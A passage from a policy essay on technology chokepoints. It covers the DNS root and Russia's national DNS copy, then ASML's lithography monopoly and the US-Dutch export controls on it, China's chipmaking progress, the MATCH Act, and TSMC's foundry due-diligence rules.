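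ICANN could use its contracts to control more than it does now. A registry can suspend a single name, and ICANN's trademark policy already makes the industry act against individual names. ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate the content that services carry, but its board could change that rule with the approval of the bodies that represent ICANN's stakeholders. The larger obstacle is that governments disagree sharply about speech, and one that disliked ICANN's rules on it could order its internet providers to use a different root list. ICANN's existing rules meet less resistance. Almost everyone wants a name to lead to the same place for every user, so people follow a rule that secures this without being forced to. The trademark rule is less popular, but it troubles few people.

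### Forks by order of the state

Mueller foresaw that a government could establish a rival root where entrepreneurs failed if its people communicated mostly with one another. A bakery whose customers are 98 per cent domestic would gain almost nothing from a name in a voluntary root with 0.3 per cent of lookups. But if the state ordered every internet provider in the country to use a national root, the name would work for 98 per cent of the bakery's customers on the first day.

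Russia has built the system needed to carry out such an order. Its "sovereign internet" law created a national copy of the DNS and requires telecom operators to use it. In February 2026 volunteers tested 50 websites and found that 13, including YouTube, were no longer in the copy, according to The Insider's *Russia uses new website blocking method*. Users who tried to visit those sites saw a browser error saying that they did not exist.

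This fork fits none of Mueller's categories, because it only removes names. It avoids the problem that ruined New.net, since nobody has to buy a new name and every name the state leaves alone still works at home and abroad. A government can therefore control what its citizens look up and keep nearly all the benefits of the global system.

It cannot control them completely this way. The missing sites still opened for people who used a different resolver or a virtual private network (VPN), and Meduza's *This was Russia today* (2026) found that YouTube's removal had not fully blocked it. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that the authorities also require providers to install state equipment that can intercept traffic, and that the regulator had blocked 469 VPN services by February.

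Central control of the directory also takes effect more uniformly than orders to individual providers. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) probed more than 59,000 Russian resolvers in April 2024 and found no name that all of them blocked. At one large provider, ER-Telecom, 14 per cent of resolvers blocked the website of Meta's Llama model, while all of them blocked Course Hero, a study site.

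The national copy also weakens any threat to delete .ru, because Russians could keep using .ru names at home even though foreigners would lose access to them. Russia still has a reason to stay in the official root, because its exporters, media and e-mail users need foreigners to find them.

### The six questions applied to the root

1. The value of the root to each user depends almost entirely on what others choose. If a perfect copy appeared overnight, nobody would gain by moving to it.

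2. Multi-homing is easy. A rival can copy the official list and a shop can own names in both roots. That has not helped rivals, because most people use whichever resolver their provider or browser has preset, and those presets decide whom a name can reach.

3. A voluntary rival needs a large share of the world's resolvers before its names are worth buying. A few internet providers and browser makers control many of the presets, and a government can command all the providers in its country at once.

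4. A substitute costs very little and takes days to set up. The root's leverage therefore cannot rest on the time a rival needs to catch up. It lasts as long as no one who commands many resolvers has a strong enough reason to leave.

5. The controller sees very little of what people do with names, and through the file itself it can refuse only whole top-level domains. Contracts allow finer control over generic endings, but most national registries answer to their own country's law.

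6. ICANN and Verisign are both American, so US courts and sanctions law can reach them, although Washington gave up its formal oversight of the root in 2016. Other governments command the internet providers on their own territory. The United States might be able to force a deletion from the official file, but it could not make resolvers in Russia or China honour it.

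## Lithography machines

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto a wafer, the thin disc of silicon that a factory later cuts into chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips, and nearly all of the immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print earlier generations. A rival machine would be very hard to build but would easily find users, which makes ASML's position almost the reverse of ICANN's.

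### How a DUV machine prints a circuit

A modern chip has dozens of patterned layers, and the factory repeats the same steps for each one:

1. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a material that hardens or softens in light.
2. The lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and lenses project a smaller image of it onto the wafer.
3. The factory washes off the soft resist and etches the uncovered surface with a corrosive chemical.
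4. It strips off the remaining resist and prepares the wafer for the next layer.

The narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense pattern is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k depends on how well the factory tunes its process, and it cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so its limit is about 10 nm, even with an NA of only 0.33.

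Chipmakers name each generation of their process after a length, such as 7 nm, but these names are now just labels. The finest wires in a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide. An immersion machine cannot print them in one exposure, but it can with multipatterning, which splits a layer's pattern across several exposures. The factory prints every second line, then the lines between them.

The second pattern has to line up precisely with the first. If it is 3 nm off, gaps that should be 20 nm wide become 17 nm and 23 nm, and some chips fail. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay", and export rules use it to separate the better DUV machines from the worse ones.

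Multipatterning also uses more machine time. If a layer needs four passes instead of one, the machine finishes a quarter as many wafers. Each pass can also spoil chips. In an invented example where a design has 20 fine layers and every pass ruins 1 per cent of the chips, 82 per cent survive with one pass per layer, but only 45 per cent survive with four. A factory without EUV can therefore make advanced chips and still struggle to make many of them at a reasonable cost. SMIC, China's largest foundry, built its third-generation 7 nm process using multipatterning without EUV, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

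### Why EUV needs molten tin and special mirrors

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Only the German company Zeiss makes mirrors that are good enough. The mirrors have many layers, each a few nanometres thick, and still reflect only about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections less than 3 per cent is left, so the source has to be very bright.

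ASML's machines make EUV light from tin. As Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a laser hits 50,000 tiny tin droplets a second, each one twice, and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The tin becomes a plasma that emits the light. The light source has more than 450,000 parts, and only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build it, with a laser from the German company Trumpf.

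Copying the parts would not be enough for a rival. ASML stations engineers beside its customers' machines, and these engineers can learn some jobs only by doing them, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the tin source.

### How ASML came to be the only maker

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between the electronics company Philips and ASM International. Government subsidies covered about half of its research budget in the early years. Decisions in the United States, where much of the early EUV research took place, contributed a good deal to its later monopoly.

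In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for that research, and Intel formed a consortium to continue it. ASML and Zeiss started their own in 1998, and the two consortia merged a year later. Intel wanted more potential suppliers of EUV machines, but trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence to make the machines. Two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also held a licence. Dylan reports that this left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents. Developing a working product then took research spending estimated in the tens of billions of dollars.

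ASML's dominance is therefore almost entirely supply-side concentration. A Chinese factory could use a good Chinese machine even if factories in Taiwan and Korea kept buying ASML's. Switching takes time, since a factory tunes its process to a particular model and may need months to approve a new one for production, but each factory can switch without the others.

### Other ways to print a chip

Engineers have tried to avoid using EUV. Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into the resist, so it needs no short-wavelength light. Canon has invested in it for years, but stamps with very small features wear out. Dylan reports that analysts do not expect the method to replace EUV for leading-edge chips soon. Other machines draw patterns directly with many electron beams, which is precise but slow. In directed self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into regular patterns, but circuits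 also need irregular ones.

X-rays have wavelengths of around a nanometre and could in principle print finer features than EUV light. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s. They had no good way to shrink the image, so the mask had to carry the pattern at its final size, which made the mask very hard to manufacture. The best X-ray sources were also large particle accelerators. The American start-up Substrate revived the idea in 2025 with a smaller accelerator and showed test patterns. These are an early step, because a factory needs a machine that can align successive patterns on thousands of wafers.

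If Canon or Substrate succeeded, ASML would lose its monopoly, but this wouldn't help China much because the Japanese or US government could restrict the new machines too. The effectiveness of export controls depends mainly on whether anyone outside the allied countries can build a substitute.

### Controls on exports to China

The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019. Chinese factories could still buy immersion DUV machines and use multipatterning, so later rules covered those machines too. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and pressed its allies to do the same. President Biden raised the issue of DUV machines with Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished agreement that month. The table uses Dylan's account of the rules up to 2024 and adds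 the bill now before Congress.

| Date | Government | Machines affected | Overlay threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | All EUV | None |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | 1.50 nm or less |
| October 2023 | United States | NXT:1970i and 1980i, if for advanced chips | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm |
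| December 2024 | United States | ASML machines re-exported from third countries | Varies |
| Proposed in April 2026 | United States | All immersion DUV | None |

The United States has used two legal rules to control machines that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands. US export law usually covers a foreign product bound for China only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. In October 2023, the United States lowered that threshold to zero for certain DUV machines, so a single controlled American part was enough. The foreign direct product rule, which it used in December 2024, extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

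The Dutch rule of September 2024 covered the same lithography machines as the American rule of 2023. The Dutch government had to adopt the American threshold, but it regained the licensing decision, because the American rule no longer applied to those machines once the Dutch rule was in force.

### What the negotiators said

The Netherlands seems to have the best chokepoint a small country could hope for. Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether it gave the Dutch any power over the United States. Over a few weeks in 2026, Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments who took part in the 2022–2024 DUV negotiations. The post previews a longer paper.

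The interviewees largely agreed that, without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted DUV machines when they did. One former US official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". The Dutch had reason to resist because ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, most of it in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and 70 per cent of its immersion sales that year came from China.

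#### Signs that the Dutch had leverage

The United States restricted its own companies first, in October 2022, and Lam Research, an American equipment maker, suffered most. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, said at the time that allies wanted it to have "skin in the game". A former official told Dylan that the October rules were a "bet" on getting the Dutch to agree quickly. The rules also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV.

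The Dutch government was slow to act on the January agreement. Its rule came five months later, and in September 2023 it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 was useful to the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had forced it to act.

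Interviewees also credited the Dutch with a small team of officials who knew the technology well, close cooperation with ASML, and the personal attention of Rutte and his national security adviser.

#### Why Dylan thinks they had little

The interviews gave a less flattering explanation for most of this. The United States would not have restricted its own companies in 2022 unless it expected the rules to slow Chinese chipmaking. The US and Dutch governments had agreed on the whole timetable in advance, so the delay between the agreement and the Dutch rule was not a concession. The United States objected when it learned how many machines ASML was shipping under the September licences, and the Dutch government revoked licences for the two best models in January 2024.

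Several former US officials regretted not moving faster. They could have applied the foreign direct product rule, which one called a "pistol on the table", from the start. They held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to work with allies rather than coerce them. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. No former US official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

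Dylan attributes this to ASML's dependence on the United States. The company makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light sources in California, another subsidiary makes inspection tools there, and ASML has a large research centre in Connecticut. The machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software. If the Dutch government stopped EUV deliveries, it would badly hurt American technology companies, but the US government could cripple ASML in return and then extend the dispute to finance or defence. One interviewee said it was "hard to see the Dutch winning out."

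Dylan concludes that a middle-sized country needs an input that is hard to replace, that cutting it off must hurt the larger country more than the smaller one, and that the smaller one must be able to survive the response.

#### How much the interviews can show

A few weeks of conversations with officials at this level can only produce a small sample, though few people took part in the talks. A bigger weakness is that every interview quotation Dylan attributes to either side comes from a former US official. These officials may prefer to remember their restraint as generosity towards an ally, and a Dutch negotiator might describe the same months differently.

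There is also no sign that the Dutch ever threatened to withhold machines from American customers or their suppliers, so we can't learn from the interviews how Washington would have reacted. The value that Biden's officials placed on the alliance was also partly tied to ASML, since a country with a vital company is a more valuable ally. The worry that foreign companies would remove American parts is evidence of a slower kind of leverage, which suppliers exert through their design choices.

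The evidence shows that ASML did not give the Dutch government a veto over American policy. It is less clear whether ASML helped the Dutch delay that policy. ASML delivered dozens of machines to China in late 2023, and those machines will keep printing chips for years.

### The MATCH Act

The US Congress is considering a bill that would give allies much less leeway on export controls. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. As introduced, the bill would ban sales of all immersion DUV machines to China "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, with one possible extension of 90 days. After that, the United States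 would impose its own controls on their exports, covering any machine with controlled American content. The law would expire after five years.

The bill would also ban servicing at advanced Chinese factories and at any plant belonging to one of five named companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT. It defines servicing to include repairs, training, remote troubleshooting and software updates.

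Restricting maintenance may matter more than banning sales. More than 300 ASML machines already operate in China, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to expand for three years, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article from the Dutch technology news site IO+. The article also says that without ASML's maintenance, a factory's yields would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months. This estimate is untested, and Chinese engineers could slow the decline by taking parts from spare machines. But it implies that a supplier of complicated machinery, unlike the seller of a simpler product, keeps some power over a customer after the sale.

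In November 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable". The government wants to decide licences itself, case by case. It also fears for ASML, which earned 33 per cent of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025. Roger Dassen, the company's chief financial officer, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut total revenue by 14 to 15 per cent.

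Congress has changed the bill several times. A June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gave allies 240 days and required a licence for servicing instead of banning it. By December the deadline was back to 150 days but the licence rule remained, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

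The bill's passage looked likely at that point but has since become less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against it. The European trade commissioner had also objected, saying that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. If the interviews are right about where power lies, the Dutch will do better by persuading senators than by threatening to withhold machines, and so far they have relied on persuasion.

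### How far China has got

China has moved beyond prototypes in immersion DUV. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass production and would deliver the first machines this year to SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. Its two sources would not name the manufacturer. ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent on the news. ChinaTechNews.com, which summarised the report, added that some critical parts still come from Japan and that the machines are less reliable and perform worse than ASML's.

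Chinese EUV is much further off. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that China's EUV prototype had not made any chips. In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt prototype light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put it three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines have had sources of about 250 watts since the late 2010s, and the newer ones are stronger. Because the resist needs a fixed dose of light, a 15-watt source would take about seventeen times as long as a 250-watt one to expose the same wafer.

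| | China | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines, 2026 | About 5 | 130 |
| Immersion DUV machines, 2027 (planned) | About 20 | About 169 |
| EUV machines | A prototype | About 70 a year |
| EUV light source | 15 watts (prototype) | 250 watts or more |

The 2027 figure for ASML assumes that output grows in line with the company's planned 30 per cent increase in capacity. On these numbers, China's output would quadruple, but the gap between its output and ASML's would still widen from 125 machines to 149.

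However, ASML sells to the whole world, and China only has to replace the machines it would have bought. If China took 45 per cent of ASML's immersion machines, as it did in 2023, that would be about 58 of this year's 130. Twenty domestic machines would then replace a third of that number, but less than a third of the output, because the domestic machines are worse. China would still be far from independent, but the fork is more serious than it appears from the figures of 5 and 130.

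#### Forecasts

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not produce immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five machines with imported parts hardly amount to commercial scale, so it seems premature to treat this forecast as already wrong, as some commentators did after the July report. If Chinese companies deliver 20 machines in 2027 and factories use them for ordinary production, the predicted date will look much too late.

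Opinions on EUV differ as widely. Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubted China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that controls are pointless. He said China had announced a 193 nm machine years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. The new immersion machines may soon weaken that comparison. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry representative, expects the country's lithography companies to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, but he did not say that this would include EUV.

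### Whether tighter controls buy time

ASML's Dassen told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of rival technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML has an obvious reason to say this, because it expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China.

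It is still plausible that a ban would help a Chinese manufacturer improve its machines. A new manufacturer improves its machines by selling them and fixing what goes wrong, but factories that can buy from ASML have little reason to buy from a new manufacturer. A ban would give them one. Three of the five companies that the bill names are also the first buyers of the Chinese machine.

Supporters of the bill want to make existing machines useless before China can replace them. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that ending service could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. The timing of the Chinese programme supports their case, because SMIC began testing a domestic immersion machine in September 2025, seven months before Baumgartner introduced the bill, and Beijing would be unlikely to cancel the programme if the bill failed. The bill could also slow the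 programme by restricting supplies to every Chinese maker of chip equipment, since those companies still need Japanese parts.

Suppose, using invented dates, that China would match ASML's immersion machines in 2036 if sales continued, but in 2033 if a ban began in 2027. The ban would deny China the machines for six years, but the allies would lose the chance to impose one between 2033 and 2036. A government that wants to limit Chinese chip production as soon as possible should prefer the 2027 ban, while one that would rather keep the threat in reserve for a crisis should prefer to wait.

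EUV is the best evidence for supporters of delay, since China has no working substitute seven years after the block began. Immersion DUV is a weaker case because China already has hundreds of the machines and has started to build its own. For DUV machines, most of the remaining leverage is in servicing and components.

### The six questions applied to lithography

1. The value of a machine to one factory does not depend on what other factories use.

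2. A factory can run machines from ASML, Nikon and a Chinese maker side by side, after some months of testing. Multi-homing is therefore easy wherever a second supplier exists. For EUV there is none, and multipatterning with DUV machines is a costly partial way round the problem.

3. One factory can leave alone. The maker of a substitute does need enough orders to recover its costs, but the Chinese state can pay for development and tell SMIC what to buy.

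4. An EUV substitute would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, and most outside experts expect it to take around a decade or more. For immersion DUV, limited production has begun, and forecasts of commercial scale run from the late 2020s to the mid-2030s.

5. ASML can refuse to sell a machine and, if governments require it, refuse to maintain one. Its engineers may learn a good deal about how a factory runs, but not where the finished chips end up. Lithography controls can therefore ration a country's capacity to make advanced chips, but they cannot enforce a rule about how anyone uses AI.

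6. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the United States can override it through American parts and technology. Germany could in principle stop the mirrors and lasers. China has no authority over the company, but it has rules against complying with foreign sanctions, and ASML could face penalties there if it obeyed an American order to stop servicing Chinese machines.

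## Foundries, chip packaging and memory

ASML sells EUV machines to Samsung and Intel as well as to TSMC, yet TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI accelerators. It leads mostly because its rivals have not matched its manufacturing skill. Customers who leave must also redo much of their design work. Foundries also interest regulators because they handle every chip before the customer does, so they can check individual orders. The US government has required them to do so since January 2025.

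### From wafer to finished package

Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia, own no chip factories. They send a design to a foundry, and production then goes through several stages:

1. The foundry builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, layer by layer, over roughly three months.
2. It tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon.
3. Meanwhile, a memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It thins a set of memory dies, runs thousands of vertical connections through them and stacks them on a base die, which passes data to and from the processor.
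4. A packaging line sets the processor and several memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board.
5. The line mounts the assembly on a larger base and tests it again.

Packaging mistakes are expensive because each one can waste a good processor and eight good stacks of memory. If a package has eight memory stacks and the packaging line attaches each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of the packages work (0.99⁸). If the line succeeds 95 per cent of the time, only 66 per cent work.

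| Stage | Largest supplier | Its share | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry work, all chips | TSMC | 72.5% (second quarter of 2026) | Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% |
| AI accelerators | TSMC | 99% (2024) | Samsung |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% | Samsung, Intel, specialist packagers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | About 57% | Samsung, Micron |

The foundry shares come from the research firm TrendForce. TSMC's 72.5% is a record (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), but it understates the company's importance to AI because it includes simple chips for cars and televisions that many foundries can make.

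Capacity is tight at every stage. TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines were full in the second quarter, and memory was in general shortage, according to TrendForce figures published by the Chinese financial outlet 金融界 in *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高* (2026). A customer that TSMC turns away may therefore find no other supplier with spare capacity. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly than before on its October earnings call.

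Buyers of HBM have somewhat more choice, since all three makers follow a common technical standard. But the OECD notes that the standards have lagged behind new products and that Nvidia has used customised memory. The memory makers also need foundries, because the newest base dies are logic chips. SK Hynix gets its base dies from TSMC. Samsung's own foundry also makes them, and new orders for them helped its second-quarter revenue, 蘇 (2026) reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* for the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

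### Why a factory can work and still be costly

Dust and process errors leave defects on every wafer. If the defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, the share of good dies is

good share = e^(−defect density × die area).

An AI processor may cover 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², the share of dies without defects is e^(−0.8), or 45 per cent. At 0.3 defects per cm², it falls to e^(−2.4), or 9 per cent. The same defect density ruins a much smaller share of smaller dies.

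| Die area | Good share at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good share at 0.3 | Cost of a good die at 0.3, relative to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² (a phone chip) | 90% | 74% | 1.2 times |
| 2 cm² | 82% | 55% | 1.5 times |
| 8 cm² (a large AI chip) | 45% | 9% | 5 times |

A foundry with three times TSMC's defect density could compete for phone chips by offering a modest discount and still be a poor place to make AI chips. A standard wafer holds about 64 whole dies of 8 cm². If a finished wafer costs $20,000 at either foundry, each working die costs about $700 at TSMC and $3,400 at the other.

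These defect densities are illustrative, and the formula underestimates how many dies each foundry could sell. Designers build in spare processing cores and switch off the faulty ones, so many dies with defects are still saleable. They can also split a large processor into smaller dies. Using four dies of 2 cm² would raise the weaker foundry's share of defect-free dies from 9 to 55 per cent, but a packaging line would then have to join them, and TSMC leads in packaging too.

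The extra $2,700 adds less than a tenth to the price of an accelerator that sells for $30,000, and a government that badly wanted its own chips would pay it. The lost output is harder to replace. From 10,000 wafers a month, the better foundry gets about 290,000 good dies and the weaker one 58,000. To match that output, the weaker foundry needs either fewer defects or five times as many wafers, and processing more wafers requires more lithography machines. Export controls on those machines therefore do more damage to a foundry with poor yields.

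Foundries reduce defects by running wafers, finding out why dies failed and adjusting the process, so the company with the most orders gets the most practice. TSMC's foundry revenue was about $40.2 billion in the second quarter, twelve times Samsung's $3.26 billion. TSMC also has more money for its next factory. It kept 66.4 per cent of its revenue after production costs in the third quarter, according to the Korean site inews24 (박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Intel invested $32 billion before it recently started large-scale advanced production in the United States, the OECD reports.

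### Design kits and shared blocks

Each foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files that describes the transistors the foundry can make and how close together the wires can be. Engineers load the kit into their design software and lay out the chip within those limits. A layout for TSMC's 3 nm process will not work at Samsung, even though Samsung also has a process called 3 nm.

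Designers also license ready-made blocks, such as the circuit that connects a chip to a USB port. The seller has to adapt and test many of these blocks for each manufacturing process. Three companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Arm, supply more than 60 per cent of design software and 70 per cent of licensed blocks, according to the OECD. American firms held 96 per cent of the design software market in about 2021, which gives the US government another way to restrict chipmaking. Lin cautions in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that software and blocks are easier to transfer than machinery, so control over them may not last.

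Suppose moving a design to another foundry costs $200 million. For a company that sells a million chips, that adds $200 per chip, which is trivial compared with the yield gap above. For a start-up that sells 20,000, it adds $10,000 per chip, so the start-up will probably stay where it is. Designers replace their AI accelerators every year or two and have to redo much of the layout for a new process anyway, so changing foundry is cheapest between generations.

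These are switching costs, though the blocks add a weak network effect. Sellers adapt them first for the process with the most customers, so each new TSMC customer makes TSMC slightly more convenient for the others. A large customer can overcome this by paying the seller to adapt the blocks it needs. If there were an exact copy of TSMC that accepted the same design files, a customer could move there without waiting for others to move.

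### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In 2020 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Four years later the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chip matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

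The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later put the number of dies at more than two million. In November 2024, US officials ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, they added Sophgo to the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that a US investigation could cost TSMC $1 billion or more, since export law allows a fine of twice the value of the transactions. $1 billion is about 2 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Losing access to American equipment is probably a greater threat to a company of that size than the fine.

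The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained why a foundry might miss such an order. The customer's contract may forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The customer may also have the dies packaged elsewhere. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as suspicious. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine it with others.

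### The foundry due-diligence rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped relying on what customers told foundries about their chips' performance. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry or packager to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or newer process is a restricted data-centre chip. The company then needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world, unless someone the US government trusts can vouch for it.

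| Who vouches | Conditions in the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| The designer | It is one of 33 companies that BIS approved, such as Nvidia and Apple, or is based in Taiwan or an allied country and lets the foundry report on its orders |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| The packager | It is one of 24 approved companies and confirms the same limit |

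For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS chose measures that the companies can check. A foundry knows which process it used and can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the process's transistor density.

A typical 7 nm process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. At that density, a 100 mm² phone chip has about 9 billion transistors, well below the limit of 30 billion. A die reaches the limit at about 333 mm², and Huawei's AI dies are larger than that. The limit applies to the whole package, so two 200 mm² dies with 18 billion transistors each exceed it when packaged together, with 36 billion in total. A customer therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting a large chip in two, provided that the packager is honest.

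BIS said the rule was practical because only a few foundries can make such chips, so reports from them cover a far larger number of designers and packagers. Each quarter, the foundry must send BIS the names, models and quantities of the chips it made for designers that qualify by location instead of prior approval. It must also fill in a questionnaire about each of these designers that covers warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination. TSMC's factories in Taiwan thus give the US government information as well as the power to refuse.

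An order like Sophgo's would now be much harder to place. A Chinese designer cannot qualify by location, and neither TSMC nor an approved packager could truthfully certify a large AI die as below the limit. A front company in an allied country would have a better chance until officials looked into its ownership. The rule also relies on foundries to investigate their own paying customers, so its effectiveness depends largely on whether foundries expect BIS to check.

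#### Changes in 2026

The temporary option to qualify by location was due to narrow on 13 April 2026, when designers would have to apply for formal approval to keep using it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, an applicant can keep its status for 180 days while officials consider the request. The bureau expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

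Since January, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has also required exporters to show that sales of certain AI chips to China will not divert foundry capacity from American customers.

A stricter version of the due-diligence rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the number of ways to clear a chip if its designer is based in a country subject to a licence requirement for AI chips. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent is based in such a country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the bureau may still revise the details.

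Three days later, Morales (2026) wrote in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC had reportedly halted deliveries to Chinese customers, who now had to prove that their chips were allowed. The halt threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, because the rule covers 16 nm and 14 nm processes, which are about a decade old. The South Korean newspaper ETNews reported fears for Samsung's foundry and local packagers, because BIS had sharply reduced the fast track for chips handled by approved packagers (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

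BIS wants to stop Chinese firms from ordering AI chips through shell companies in other countries, and a broad rule leaves fewer gaps. But as with lithography machines, a ban can send customers to a Chinese rival. A television chip designer that cannot use TSMC will probably try SMIC, and the extra orders could slowly improve SMIC's yields.

### Second sources under allied governments

Samsung is the only other foundry with substantial sales of advanced chips to outside customers. It has concentrated on custom AI chips for large technology companies, and in 2025 it won a $16.5 billion order from Tesla. It raised its prices for 5/4 nm and newer processes this year, which suggests that customers who cannot get enough from TSMC are willing to pay. Its share of all foundry revenue still slipped to 5.9 per cent because other foundries grew faster.

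Intel spent decades making mainly its own chips and has struggled to win outside orders, but the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in 2025 and Nvidia has also invested. Rapidus, which the Japanese government has heavily funded, showed working 2 nm transistors in 2025 and plans mass production in 2027. It has no record of high-volume manufacturing, and even with working transistors, defects could leave too few usable large dies to produce them cheaply.

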